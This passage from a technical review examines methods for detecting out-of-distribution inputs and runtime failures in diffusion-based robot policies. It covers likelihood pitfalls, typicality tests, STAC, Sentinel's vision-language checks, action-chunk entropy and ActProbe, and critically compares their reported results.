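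Kamkari and colleagues also checked whether numerical error caused the wrong rankings. Their standard setting used 25 solver steps and, at each step, 25 random probes for the Hutchinson estimator. On two of the failing dataset pairs, they increased the number of steps with the probes fixed at 500, then the number of probes with the steps fixed at 500. More steps made the estimates more precise, but the unfamiliar images still had higher likelihoods. Using more than 25 probes hardly changed the likelihoods. For clothing against digits, the AUC even fell slightly as the number of steps grew.

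In the same experiments, Kamkari and colleagues also compared images that the diffusion models had generated with images from unfamiliar datasets. The AUC was 0.000 to three decimals in all 12 greyscale pairings, even where the likelihood had correctly ranked real familiar images above unfamiliar ones. The generated images therefore almost always had lower likelihoods than the unfamiliar ones. If action chunks behave similarly, a robot monitor that sets its threshold on demonstrated chunks could raise alarms on ordinary generated ones.

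### Density and volume

A likelihood is a density, and a region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume. In high dimensions, the volume can matter far more than the density. For a standard Gaussian with 32 dimensions, the size of a Push-T chunk, the log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre, and the squared distance of a sample averages 32. The centre is therefore about 16 nats more likely than a typical sample, or nearly nine million times as dense. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because halving a ball's radius divides its volume by $2^{32}$. Only about one sample in 200,000 lands closer to the centre than half the typical distance of $\sqrt{32}$.

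Almost all samples lie in a shell around that distance. Statisticians call this region the typical set, which contains the points whose negative log-density is close to its average, the entropy. A detector that flags only low-density points would accept the centre as the most familiar point, although the model almost never generates it.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, studied which images lie in the densest regions of image diffusion models. Their sampler denoises in the usual way down to a chosen noise level, then stops adding fresh noise and follows only the deterministic part of the process. The resulting images had higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, but they were blank, cartoon-like or blurred, depending on the chosen noise level, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

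Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by compressed file size. This probably overstates the link for ordinary photographs, because the set consisted of 192 images at each of seven blur strengths. The direction is still clear, and it is consistent with the result for house numbers, which are simpler than photographs of animals. These studies did not test action chunks. The closest equivalent of a blurred image would be a smooth chunk with little detail in its motion, so a robot that freezes or drifts in a straight line could score as very familiar.

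Testing for the typical set is one way to catch inputs that are too likely. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed the anomaly score

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right|$$

for a batch of $M$ inputs, where $H$ is the model's entropy. In practice they estimated $H$ as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, which worked better than averaging over generated samples. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar data. The test detected several of the datasets that had fooled the plain likelihood, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of model. It also has a blind spot: if the unfamiliar data's typical set lies inside the model's, the two kinds of data have the same likelihoods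 and the test cannot separate them. The larger the model's entropy, the more room there is for this to happen.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Typicality explains how a dense region can contain little probability, but not why unfamiliar images end up in one. Kamkari and colleagues explain this with local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an input can vary while staying on the surface around which the model concentrates its density. A photograph of a dog can vary in more ways than a picture of a house number, so its local intrinsic dimension is higher.

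They illustrate the idea with a three-dimensional model. Most of its probability lies on a thin sheet with width 1 in two directions and thickness $\varepsilon$ in the third. A small share $\delta$ lies far away on a thread with width 1 in one direction and thickness $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The density at the centre of the thread is about $\delta/\varepsilon$ times the density at the centre of the sheet. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Making the thread thinner would raise its density further, but the share of samples that come from it would stay the same.

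This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. If the unfamiliar data had more dimensions than the familiar data, a high density over them would be combined with a large volume, and the model would regularly generate such data. The account does not explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles gives any noticeable density to house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that invertible networks mainly learn local pixel correlations, which most natural images share. They suspect something similar happens in diffusion models but do not establish it.

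The denoiser can estimate the local intrinsic dimension. The detector makes many copies of an input, adds a little noise to each and runs the denoiser on them. The outputs point back towards the surface, at right angles to it, so the number of independent directions among them is the number of directions that lead off the surface. Subtracting this from the input's total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the surface. The method needs more copies than there are values in the input, which means over 3,000 denoiser calls for a small colour image but only a few dozen for a Push-T chunk.

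Kamkari and colleagues built a detector that flags an input if either its likelihood or its local intrinsic dimension is low. Using both quantities raised the AUC from 0.064 to 0.944 on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, and from 0.240 to 0.912 on clothing against digits. Other pairs improved less. The AUC reached only 0.648 on CIFAR-10 against photographs of faces, and went from 0.452 to 0.458 on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, a varied set of small photographs.

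The reported improvement somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice. The AUC is calculated using whichever pair of thresholds gives the fewest misses at each false-alarm rate. Some pairs ignore the dimension, so the combined detector can never do worse than the likelihood alone in this comparison. Someone deploying it would have to choose both thresholds without seeing any unfamiliar data.

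### Comparing with a second density

If the density of the unfamiliar data were known, the best possible detector would rank inputs by the ratio $p_{\text{familiar}}(x)/p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)$. Ranking by the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that the denominator is constant, meaning that unfamiliar data are uniformly distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that the likelihood is the optimal detector in that case.

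But whether data are uniform depends on the coordinates that describe them. Kamkari and colleagues cite an argument by Le Lan and Dinh that the ranking of likelihoods can change when the same data are written in different coordinates. In one dimension, for example, replacing every value by its percentile under the model loses no information, but it makes the density 1 everywhere, so the likelihood can no longer rank inputs.

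Likelihood-ratio methods replace the constant denominator with something that captures what familiar and unfamiliar images have in common. One version trains a second network on distorted training images. Another compares denoising losses at different noise levels and needs only the original diffusion model. Kamkari and colleagues ran the latter on their own models:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood and dimension |
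|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.240 | 0.781 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.064 | 0.829 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.360 | 0.553 | 0.648 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.996 | 0.224 | 0.996 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.326 | 0.996 |

The ratio fixes the well-known failures but does worse on cases that the plain likelihood already handled. Kamkari and colleagues had to adapt the method to a different formulation of diffusion, which may have hurt its results. However, the version with a second network showed the same reversal on their invertible networks, where it lowered the AUC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.302. Researchers often leave out the easy direction because the plain likelihood handles it, which can make a correction look better than it is. Developers cannot know in advance whether an unfamiliar scene will be simpler or more complex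 than a robot's training scenes, so its monitor must handle both.

An alternative to using a second density is to compute the likelihood on a better representation of the input. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on feature vectors from a pretrained image encoder instead of on pixels. With ImageNet, a large photograph collection, as the familiar data, the likelihood reached an average AUC over four unfamiliar datasets of 0.932 with the encoder DINOv2, but only 0.638 with the encoder MAE. A simple nearest-neighbour distance gave 0.931 and 0.666 on the same features, so the choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice between density and distance.

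*Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) splits each image into coarse and fine components and reports better likelihood-based OOD detection than earlier methods. The transformations preserve volume, so they leave a given density unchanged, and the gain must come from what the networks learn about the rearranged image.

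### The likelihood of an action given an observation

All these image models estimate how probable the input itself is. For a policy, the input is the observation, whose log-density is the last term in

$$\log p(A, O) = \log p(A \mid O) + \log p(O)$$

The policy supplies only the first term on the right.

A case with a single action dimension shows what can go wrong. In a familiar scene, the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Both routes are good, and the policy chooses them equally often. Its action distribution consists of two well-separated Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. In an unfamiliar scene, the policy has settled on one wrong action, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average log-density of the policy's own samples is minus the entropy of the distribution:

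$$\text{unfamiliar: } -\tfrac12\log(2\pi e \cdot 0.1^2) \approx 0.88, \qquad \text{familiar: } 0.88 - \log 2 \approx 0.19$$

The unfamiliar scene looks safer because the policy has one option there instead of two. Even the most probable action in the familiar scene has a log-density of 0.69, which is below the average in the unfamiliar scene. If the threshold allows false alarms on 5% of the actions in the familiar scene, the detector catches 2.2% of the wrong actions in the unfamiliar one.

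The width of the distribution has an even larger effect when a chunk contains many numbers. If 32 independent numbers each become 10% less variable, the average log-density rises by 3.4 nats, about five times the difference between one route and two. A policy that becomes slightly overconfident in a new scene would therefore make that scene look more familiar. If its actions spread out instead, the likelihood would fall and the detector would work. Which of these happens depends on how the network extrapolates, not on how accurately the likelihood is calculated.

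The corrections developed for images do not transfer directly to policies. They were designed to detect inputs that have high density but that the model would almost never generate, whereas a policy's action chunks are generated by the model itself. Suppose a monitor samples several chunks for one observation and compares their average log-density with the entropy of the policy's distribution for that observation. Because the chunks are drawn from the same distribution whose entropy is used, they pass this typicality test, apart from sampling noise, however strange the scene is.

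Comparing a scene's entropy with the average over the training data can at least flag the unfamiliar scene. In the example, if most training scenes offered two routes, the unfamiliar scene would differ from the average by 0.69, but so would a familiar scene with only one good route. Local intrinsic dimension is similarly ambiguous, because a precise movement, such as pushing a peg into a hole, leaves few directions in which a correct action can vary.

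Dividing by the overall probability of the action, $p(A)$, does not help either. An action that is rare in the demonstrations has a small $p(A)$, which makes the ratio $p(A \mid O)/p(A)$ larger, so a confident and unusual mistake would be scored as even more familiar than before. The missing term is $p(O)$, which requires a separate model of the observations or their embeddings. The results of Ding and colleagues suggest that such a model could work if the encoder's features separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones.

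A conditional likelihood may also depend only weakly on its condition. Cross and Ragni used Grad-TTS, a diffusion text-to-speech model, to choose between several transcripts that speech recognisers had proposed for each recording, based on the likelihood of the recording given each transcript. For Whisper's transcripts, this gave a word error rate of 4.7%, compared with 4.3% for a random choice and 3.3% for Whisper's own ranking. With a second recogniser, the likelihood did slightly better than a random choice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

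The likelihood seemed to track the sound of the voice instead. As denoising proceeded, the likelihood and the similarity to the target speaker rose, but so did the word error rate of the generated speech, from 8% to 19%. Cross and Ragni conclude that the text encoder, which sets the starting point for denoising, accounts for most of the link between text and speech. For the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the likelihood depended more on the prompt but did not reliably distinguish the right caption from one with the wrong colour or shape.

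A diffusion policy usually starts from noise that does not depend on the observation, so its denoiser has to use the observation to produce useful actions. Its likelihood is therefore less likely than the speech model's to be completely insensitive to the observation, but it could still depend mostly on how smooth the motion is and only weakly on whether the motion suits the scene. A researcher could check this on Push-T by computing the likelihood of each demonstrated action chunk twice, once with its own observation and once with an observation from another demonstration. If the two values are often close even when the block's position differs between the observations, the likelihood is a poor measure of whether the actions fit the scene.

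## Judging the policy by the actions it samples

A monitor can draw as many action chunks from a diffusion policy as time allows, even though the policy does not supply their density. The monitor keeps the observation fixed, draws a batch of starting noises and runs them through the denoiser in parallel. The resulting chunks are samples from $p(A \mid O)$. The monitor can use them to estimate how spread out the distribution is, or how far it lies from another distribution, without computing an integral over denoising paths.

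Both the sampled actions and the likelihood can indicate high confidence when the policy has settled on a wrong action. Comparing batches of sampled actions from successive decisions adds some information from outside the policy, because the robot has acted between them and the new observation reflects the result.

### Comparing successive plans

Agia and colleagues named their method STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. They reason that a policy that plans several actions ahead implicitly predicts how the scene will change. If the block in Push-T has moved about as expected after the first eight actions, the new chunks should roughly match the old ones over the remaining eight timesteps, but they are likely to differ if the block has turned in a way the demonstrations did not cover.

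Suppose each chunk has $h$ actions and the robot executes $k$ of them. At one decision, the monitor draws $B$ chunks and keeps the last $h-k$ actions of each, which gives the samples $x_1, \dots, x_B$. At the next decision, it draws another $B$ chunks and keeps the first $h-k$ actions, which gives $y_1, \dots, y_B$. Both batches now cover the same timesteps. One way to measure the distance between them is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

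$$\hat D_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x,y)], \qquad \kappa(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\beta}\right)$$

The kernel $\kappa$ measures how similar two plans are, from 1 for identical plans to near 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth $\beta$ determines how quickly it falls as the plans diverge. The MMD is large when plans resemble others from their own batch more than they resemble plans from the other batch.

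Kernel density estimation offers another route. It places a kernel on every sample and averages them, which turns each batch into a smooth density. Agia and colleagues use the two densities, $\hat p_x$ and $\hat p_y$, to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions:

$$\hat D_{\text{forward}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j} \log\frac{\hat p_y(y_j)}{\hat p_x(y_j)}, \qquad \hat D_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log\frac{\hat p_x(x_i)}{\hat p_y(x_i)}$$

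The anomaly score is the sum of these distances over the rollout so far,

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D_i, \qquad t = jk,$$

where $\hat D_i$ compares decision $i$ with decision $i+1$. Summing means that a slight but persistent disagreement, such as jitter, can eventually raise an alarm. The threshold is the value that 95% of successful rollouts stay below until they finish.

Agia and colleagues leave out the binary commands that open and close the gripper, and choose the bandwidth separately for different tasks. They sample 256 action chunks per decision on tasks where the demonstrations contain several ways of acting, and 32 on other tasks.

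### Why variance misleads

Output variance is a simpler anomaly score, defined as the variance among the chunks sampled at a single decision. A small example shows how it differs from STAC. Suppose the overlapping plan is a single number, −1 for passing the block on the left and +1 for passing it on the right, and the bandwidth is 1. Two opposite plans then have a similarity of $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$.

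| Old batch | New batch | MMD | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Variance of new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| All left | All right | 1.96 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| All right | All right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance is highest when the policy samples actions along two good routes, and zero when it abruptly reverses its plan. A variance threshold would flag the harmless case and miss the reversal, whereas all three versions of STAC rank the two correctly. Agia and colleagues found that both successful and failed rollouts could have high variance on Push-T. They also note that output variance does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which would require comparing several trained policies.

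STAC also responds to harmless changes of plan, such as when a policy with two open routes commits to the right-hand one. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, criticise STAC for typically treating such moments as uncertain. In the example, the score for committing to a route is a quarter of the score for a reversal under the MMD, a sixth under the forward KL and a third under the reverse KL. The threshold allows for these moments because successful rollouts also contain them, but a higher threshold makes small inconsistencies harder to detect.

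Batch size matters because two batches from the same distribution rarely match exactly. If the estimate includes each sample's similarity to itself, two batches drawn from the same half-left, half-right distribution have an expected MMD of about $0.98/B$, which is 0.031 for 32 samples and 0.004 for 256. Over the 37 comparisons in a full-length Push-T rollout, this sampling noise adds up to 1.1 with the smaller batch and 0.14 with the larger one. A complete reversal adds 1.96, so noise from the smaller batch could obscure much of it.

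### The Sentinel experiments

Agia and colleagues tested STAC as one half of a monitor called Sentinel. The other half is a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Sentinel uses it to check, from video of the rollout, whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either half does.

The experiments covered Push-T, Close Box, the cloth task Cover Object, and Push Chair, in which a physical mobile robot with one arm tucks a chair under a table. The policies learned from 200 demonstrations for Push-T, 50 each for Close Box and Cover Object, and 15 videos of people pushing the chair for Push Chair. In the unfamiliar test cases for Push Chair, the chair started outside the range of positions in the demonstrations. The policies received point clouds, which are sets of points on the objects' surfaces, because a 5% change in size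 may hardly be visible in a camera image. Point clouds probably also made the shifts easier to detect than they would be for a policy that uses ordinary images.

The thresholds came from 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for Push Chair. On Push-T, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. It detected 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions per chunk, but only 78% with four actions and 61% with two, while the true negative rate stayed above 95%. Agia and colleagues explain that the scene changes little within two actions, so successive plans look alike even when the policy is failing.

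The next table gives the true positive rate and then the true negative rate for the other tasks. Close Box appears twice because the researchers tested it with two sets of shifts, one that mostly caused erratic failures, such as collisions with the lids, and another that mostly caused consistent failures.

| Test | Output variance | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, erratic failures | 26% / 96% | 99% / 94% | 77% / 91% | 100% / 87% |
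| Close Box, consistent failures | 25% / 100% | 65% / 97% | 88% / 89% | 96% / 86% |
| Cover Object | 0% / 77% | 12% / 93% | 85% / 93% | 88% / 89% |
| Push Chair | 60% / 90% | 80% / 90% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 90% |

At detecting erratic failures in Close Box, STAC was 96% accurate and output variance was 72% accurate. The policy succeeded in 67% of the rollouts, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 67% accurate, only slightly worse than output variance. But STAC was only slightly more accurate than the best alternatives. A detector based on the denoising loss reached 94% on the same rollouts, although it did less well on Push-T.

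STAC's clearest advantage in Close Box was on rescaled boxes that the policy could still close. STAC with the MMD raised no alarm in 93% of those rollouts, whereas the feature-distance detectors always raised one. This supports monitoring the policy's response to an unfamiliar observation instead of the observation itself.

The evidence from Push Chair is limited because the test set contained only 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts. STAC caught two more failures than output variance did, and each method raised one false alarm.

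### Consistent mistakes and the vision-language model

STAC cannot detect a mistake that the policy plans consistently. In the small example, two batches that both go right have a distance of zero, whether or not the right-hand route succeeds. In the tests that mostly produced consistent failures, STAC detected an average of 44% of failures. It caught 65% in Close Box but only 12% in Cover Object, where successive plans agree on releasing the cloth too early.

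The vision-language model is meant to cover these cases. Its prompt describes the task, gives the elapsed time and the time limit, and includes about one video frame per second. The elapsed time matters because a slow robot halfway through a task can look the same as one that has stalled. The prompt has the model write and answer questions about how the robot and objects move, assess progress, and finish with a verdict of "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues found that letting the model write its own questions produced more accurate descriptions than giving it a fixed list.

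On Close Box, none of the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) identified more than 7% of successful rollouts from the latest frame alone. They could not distinguish closed lids from lids that were out of view, and usually classified the rollout as a failure once time had run out. With the full video, GPT-4o's true negative rate on the erratic-failure test rose to 91%.

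The best model depended heavily on the task. On Cover Object, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of successful rollouts even with video, compared with 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Close Box, Claude raised too many false alarms instead. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for one task and Claude for the other. They seem to have chosen based on the same results they report, so the combined figures are probably somewhat optimistic. For Cover Object, they also took a majority vote over three prompts, two of which included a video or images of a successful rollout. This reduced Claude's false alarm rate to 7%.

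Adding the vision-language model raised detection across the consistent-failure tests from 44% to 93%, while the false positive rate rose by seven percentage points. In Close Box, STAC alone already caught 99% of erratic failures, so the extra false alarms outweighed the gain in detection and accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

The model is also slow. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because consistent failures rarely need an urgent reaction. But the time limit for Cover Object is only 13 seconds. Claude's alarms on that task came after 12.0 seconds on average, in a test on recorded rollouts that did not have to wait for its answer. An operator would therefore have little chance to rescue the attempt. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may well be faster and more accurate. A developer would still have to check a model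 on the task at hand, because these three behaved so differently on two simulated tasks.

### The cost of sampling and STAC's weaker results elsewhere

Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible because a graphics card generates the whole batch in parallel. But in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that their version of STAC, with 256 chunks per decision, took 1.45 seconds on a workstation graphics card, so they left it out of their experiments on physical robots. Their own detector, which learns what observations look like in successful rollouts, took about 0.04 seconds or less.

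Both descriptions can be right for different settings. In Close Box, the robot executes four actions in 0.8 seconds and then decides again, so a monitor that needed 1.45 seconds would fall further behind with every decision. But STAC used only 32 chunks there, and the time depends on the size of both the network and the batch. Parallel hardware cannot shorten the sequence of denoising steps, but some policies need only 4 to 16 steps, which reduces the time for the whole batch.

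Xu and colleagues also found STAC less accurate than the original results suggest. They tested it on four simulated tasks, including placing a square nut on a rod and passing a hammer between two arms, each with and without a sudden camera shift. For flow-matching policies, STAC ranked first in four of 16 comparisons (two accuracy measures in each of eight settings) and in the top three in nine. It also raised alarms late. In the nut task without a camera shift, its average detection time was 352 steps, while a successful rollout took 151 steps on average.

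Part of the delay comes from STAC's use of a running sum. Its threshold is a total that most successful rollouts do not reach before they finish. A successful rollout ends when the task is complete, but a failed one usually continues until time runs out, so a failing rollout with only slightly larger distances will reach the threshold after a normal rollout would have ended. Even a rollout with ordinary distances will cross the threshold if it lasts long enough. Some of the detected failures in both studies may therefore be rollouts that took too long. An alarm based only on elapsed time would be a useful baseline, but neither study includes one.

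Xu and colleagues tried a version of STAC whose threshold changes during the rollout. It was faster in all eight settings and improved weighted accuracy, one of their two accuracy measures, in five. In the nut task without a camera shift, weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76 and the average detection time fell to 119 steps. In a task with a drinks can and a shifted camera, weighted accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.05. So the constant threshold explains much of the delay but not all of the inaccuracy.

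Weighted accuracy is hard to interpret because it weights the true positive rate by the share of rollouts that succeed and the true negative rate by the share that fail. The policies succeeded in at least 90% of rollouts in the unshifted nut task, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have had a weighted accuracy of at least 0.90 there, better than either version of STAC.

Two other differences could have disadvantaged STAC. Xu and colleagues used its settings from the Push-T experiment for all four tasks, although Agia and colleagues had adjusted batch size and bandwidth to the task. Xu and colleagues also left out the vision-language model to keep detection fast. Many of the failures they show involve a nut that slips from the gripper or lands crookedly on the rod, and a policy may well keep producing consistent plans after either error. If so, these failures resemble those in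 Cover Object, where STAC does poorly without the vision-language model.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline called STAC-Single, a simplified version of STAC from an earlier study. STAC-Single draws one action chunk per decision and measures how far it differs from the previous chunk on the timesteps where they overlap. Because STAC as Agia and colleagues designed it compares whole batches of chunks, the results for STAC-Single provide little evidence of how well the original method works.

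Huang and colleagues tested the closest match to the original in a separate experiment on simulated household tasks. They drew several chunks per decision from π0.5, a flow-matching policy, and compared the batches by MMD without further training. Using only the first quarter of each rollout, this method distinguished failed rollouts from successful ones with an AUC of 0.567 on one group of tasks and 0.523 on another, hardly better than guessing. Replacing the MMD with a plain mean squared error raised the AUC to 0.611 and 0.684.

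Agia and colleagues had found the reverse on Push-T, where a plain distance between the previous plan and its nearest match in the new batch did worse than any statistical distance. The different time windows could explain some of this, since STAC has few decisions to accumulate evidence from early in a rollout. Also, with the kernel above, the MMD cannot exceed 2 however far apart the plans are, whereas the squared error keeps growing. This gives the squared error an advantage if the size of a disagreement matters more than its presence. That seems plausible for policies that rarely switch between equally good routes, but neither study tested it.

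### The entropy of a batch

A monitor can also look for uncertainty within a single batch without relying on variance. Römer and colleagues use entropy, which is low when the samples fall into a few tight groups and high when they spread evenly. Estimating the entropy of a whole chunk would take far too many samples, so they treat each timestep separately. With $B$ sampled chunks of $h$ actions, the action-chunk entropy is

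$$S_{\mathrm{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{h-1} \hat E\left(a_{t+i}^{(1)}, \dots, a_{t+i}^{(B)}\right)$$

where $\hat E$ sorts the samples for one timestep into bins along each action dimension and computes the entropy from the counts.

For example, suppose the range from −1 to 1 is divided into ten equal bins. If half the samples lie at −0.9 and half at 0.9, the entropy is $\log 2 = 0.69$ and the variance is 0.81. If the samples spread evenly over the whole range, the entropy rises to $\log 10 = 2.30$ but the variance falls to 0.33. Measured by variance, but not by entropy, the policy is more uncertain when it has two clear options than when it has none. Entropy also avoids STAC's problem when a policy commits to one route, because entropy does not rise at that point.

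Because action-chunk entropy treats the timesteps separately, it cannot distinguish a policy that goes smoothly left in half its chunks and right in the other half from one that picks a side afresh at every timestep, which would shake the robot. Entropy also misses confident mistakes, since a batch of samples that all give the same wrong action has an entropy near zero. High entropy does not prove that training data is missing, because some situations allow more variety than others. In their later work on flow-based policies, Römer and colleagues note that entropy mixes epistemic uncertainty with variety in the correct actions.

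Their 2025 monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the entropy is high and the observation also looks unfamiliar. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with π0.5, entropy without further training had an AUC of 0.587 on the first group of tasks and 0.608 on the second. Huang and colleagues' reproduction of FIPER reached 0.670 and 0.710. These results suggest that entropy was a weak signal in the first quarter of a rollout, but they do not show how it behaves later.

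### Detectors that draw no extra samples

The monitors that need the least computation use only the chunk that the policy generates anyway. Some measure how smooth the chunk is. Xu and colleagues tested one such measure, SPARC, which comes from research on human movement and needs no training. It uses a Fourier transform to break the motion down into slow and fast oscillations, then computes the length of the curve that plots their strength against frequency. Jitter adds fast oscillations, which make the curve longer.

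Measuring smoothness makes sense when failing robots jitter, which Xu and colleagues say often happens in unfamiliar conditions. But on a physical towel-folding task that started with a crumpled towel, SPARC's anomaly scores spiked less clearly in failed rollouts than the scores from the team's learned detectors. SPARC also can't detect smooth failures like those in Cover Object.

ActProbe, the detector that Huang and colleagues propose, feeds two numbers from each decision into a small trained network. The first is the temporal consistency error, the mean squared difference between the new chunk and the previous one on the timesteps they share:

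$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(h-k)\,d}\sum_{i=0}^{h-k-1} \left\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-k} - a_{t+i\mid t}\right\rVert^2$$

$a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the action that the policy outputs at time $t$ for time $t+i$, and $d$ is the number of values in an action. The second number is the action chunk magnitude, the length $\lVert A_t\rVert$ of the whole chunk treated as one vector. Huang and colleagues expect it to rise when the robot makes oversized corrections. That makes sense if actions are velocities or small displacements, but if they are absolute positions, the magnitude mostly reflects where the arm is.

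The consistency error behaves differently from STAC in the left-or-right example. Suppose the policy could choose either route, draws a chunk that goes right, and at the next decision samples only chunks that go right. The error is zero because the new chunk matches the one the robot followed, whereas the MMD between the two batches is 0.49. If the policy could still choose either route at the next decision, the new chunk contradicts the old one half the time, giving an error of 4, while the MMD is zero. Using a single chunk therefore makes the error reflect the plan the robot is following, but also makes it depend on chance.

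ActProbe handles this noise with a trained recurrent network, which carries a memory from one decision to the next. The network takes the two numbers and the elapsed time as input and outputs a probability of failure. A description of the task sets its initial memory. The detector has about 24,000 trainable parameters and adds roughly 3 milliseconds per decision. Every decision in a training rollout gets the same label, success or failure, depending on how the rollout ended.

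STAC needs only successful rollouts, but ActProbe also needs labelled failures. Huang and colleagues used 50 labelled rollouts per task, and performance improved further with up to 200. Failures are easy to collect in simulation, but collecting them on a physical robot can be expensive or dangerous. A trained detector may also miss kinds of failure that weren't in its training examples.

The ActProbe experiments used four generalist policies and two simulated benchmarks. ActProbe's AUC in the first quarter of the rollout averaged 0.758 over nine combinations of policy, benchmark and task group. The strongest baseline overall, a classifier trained on the policy's internal activations, averaged about 0.71. On tasks absent from the detectors' training data, the gap widened to 0.09.

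STAC-Single uses almost the same consistency signal as ActProbe but does not learn from failures. On unseen tasks, it scored 0.652, 0.738 and 0.660 for the three policies that produce overlapping chunks, compared with 0.714, 0.763 and 0.738 for ActProbe. STAC-Single also beat the classifier that uses internal activations in two of the three cases. Much of ActProbe's ability to handle new tasks therefore seems to come from comparing successive plans, and the trained network adds 0.025 to 0.078.

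Part of that gain may come from timing. Huang and colleagues take the detector's highest output during the first quarter of each rollout. If this means a quarter of the rollout's own length, failed rollouts, which tend to last longer, contribute more decisions and larger values of elapsed time. A network that receives elapsed time as an input could use this difference to flag failures without detecting anything unusual in the actions.

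The signals also mean different things in different tasks. For tasks such as opening doors and drawers, omitting the task description lowered the AUC from 0.830 to 0.706, and replacing it with one from an unrelated category lowered the AUC to 0.491. Moving the detector to another policy was harder still. A detector trained on rollouts of GR00T, a generalist policy for humanoid robots, had an AUC between 0.581 and 0.702 on six categories of tasks performed by π0.5.

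The trial on a physical robot was the hardest test. Huang and colleagues took a detector trained in simulation and used it on a humanoid robot picking up a pear and a milk carton, with 12 rollouts for each object. ActProbe was right in six pear rollouts and five milk carton rollouts, compared with two and three for the classifier on internal activations and none and one for STAC-Single. But 11 correct out of 24 is still a poor result, because at least one of two simple strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right in 12 or more.

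## Denoising error and the shape of the denoising path

The monitors in the previous section judge finished action chunks. A detector for a diffusion model can also add noise to a sample and test how accurately the denoiser removes it, or examine the path that a sample follows between noise and data. Some of these measurements take thousands of extra denoiser calls per decision, and others take none. When applied to a policy, most of them depend heavily on how spread out the action distribution is, so they tend to miss confident mistakes.

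### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its training data. A detector can test a new image by adding a chosen amount of noise, letting the model remove it, and measuring how far the result lies from the original. The model fills in lost detail with what it learned from its training images, so an unfamiliar image should come back changed. However, any image comes back almost intact if the detector adds very little noise, and even a familiar image comes back as a different one if it adds a lot. Graham and colleagues therefore proposed an image detector in 2023 that uses reconstructions from several noise levels.

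The variational bound on the likelihood is a weighted sum of denoising errors. In the form that Li and colleagues use, each noise level contributes one KL divergence, which compares the model's distribution for the slightly cleaner sample with the correct one, given the clean original. If the two have the same variance, the weight is explicit:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(q(A^{k-1}\mid A^k, A^0)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(A^{k-1}\mid A^k, O)\right) = \frac12\left(\frac{r_{k-1}}{r_k} - 1\right)\left\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(A^k, O, k)\right\rVert^2, \qquad r_k = \frac{\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}$$

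Here $r_k$ is the signal-to-noise ratio at step $k$. With the usual noise schedules, the weight on the error is largest when the sample is almost clean. A detector that averages the same errors without these weights gives coarse structure more influence than the likelihood does.

The bound can therefore fail in the same way. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, computed it with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The bound had an AUC of 0.091 for telling CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, so the weighted denoising errors were usually smaller for the house numbers.

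### Reconstructing an action chunk

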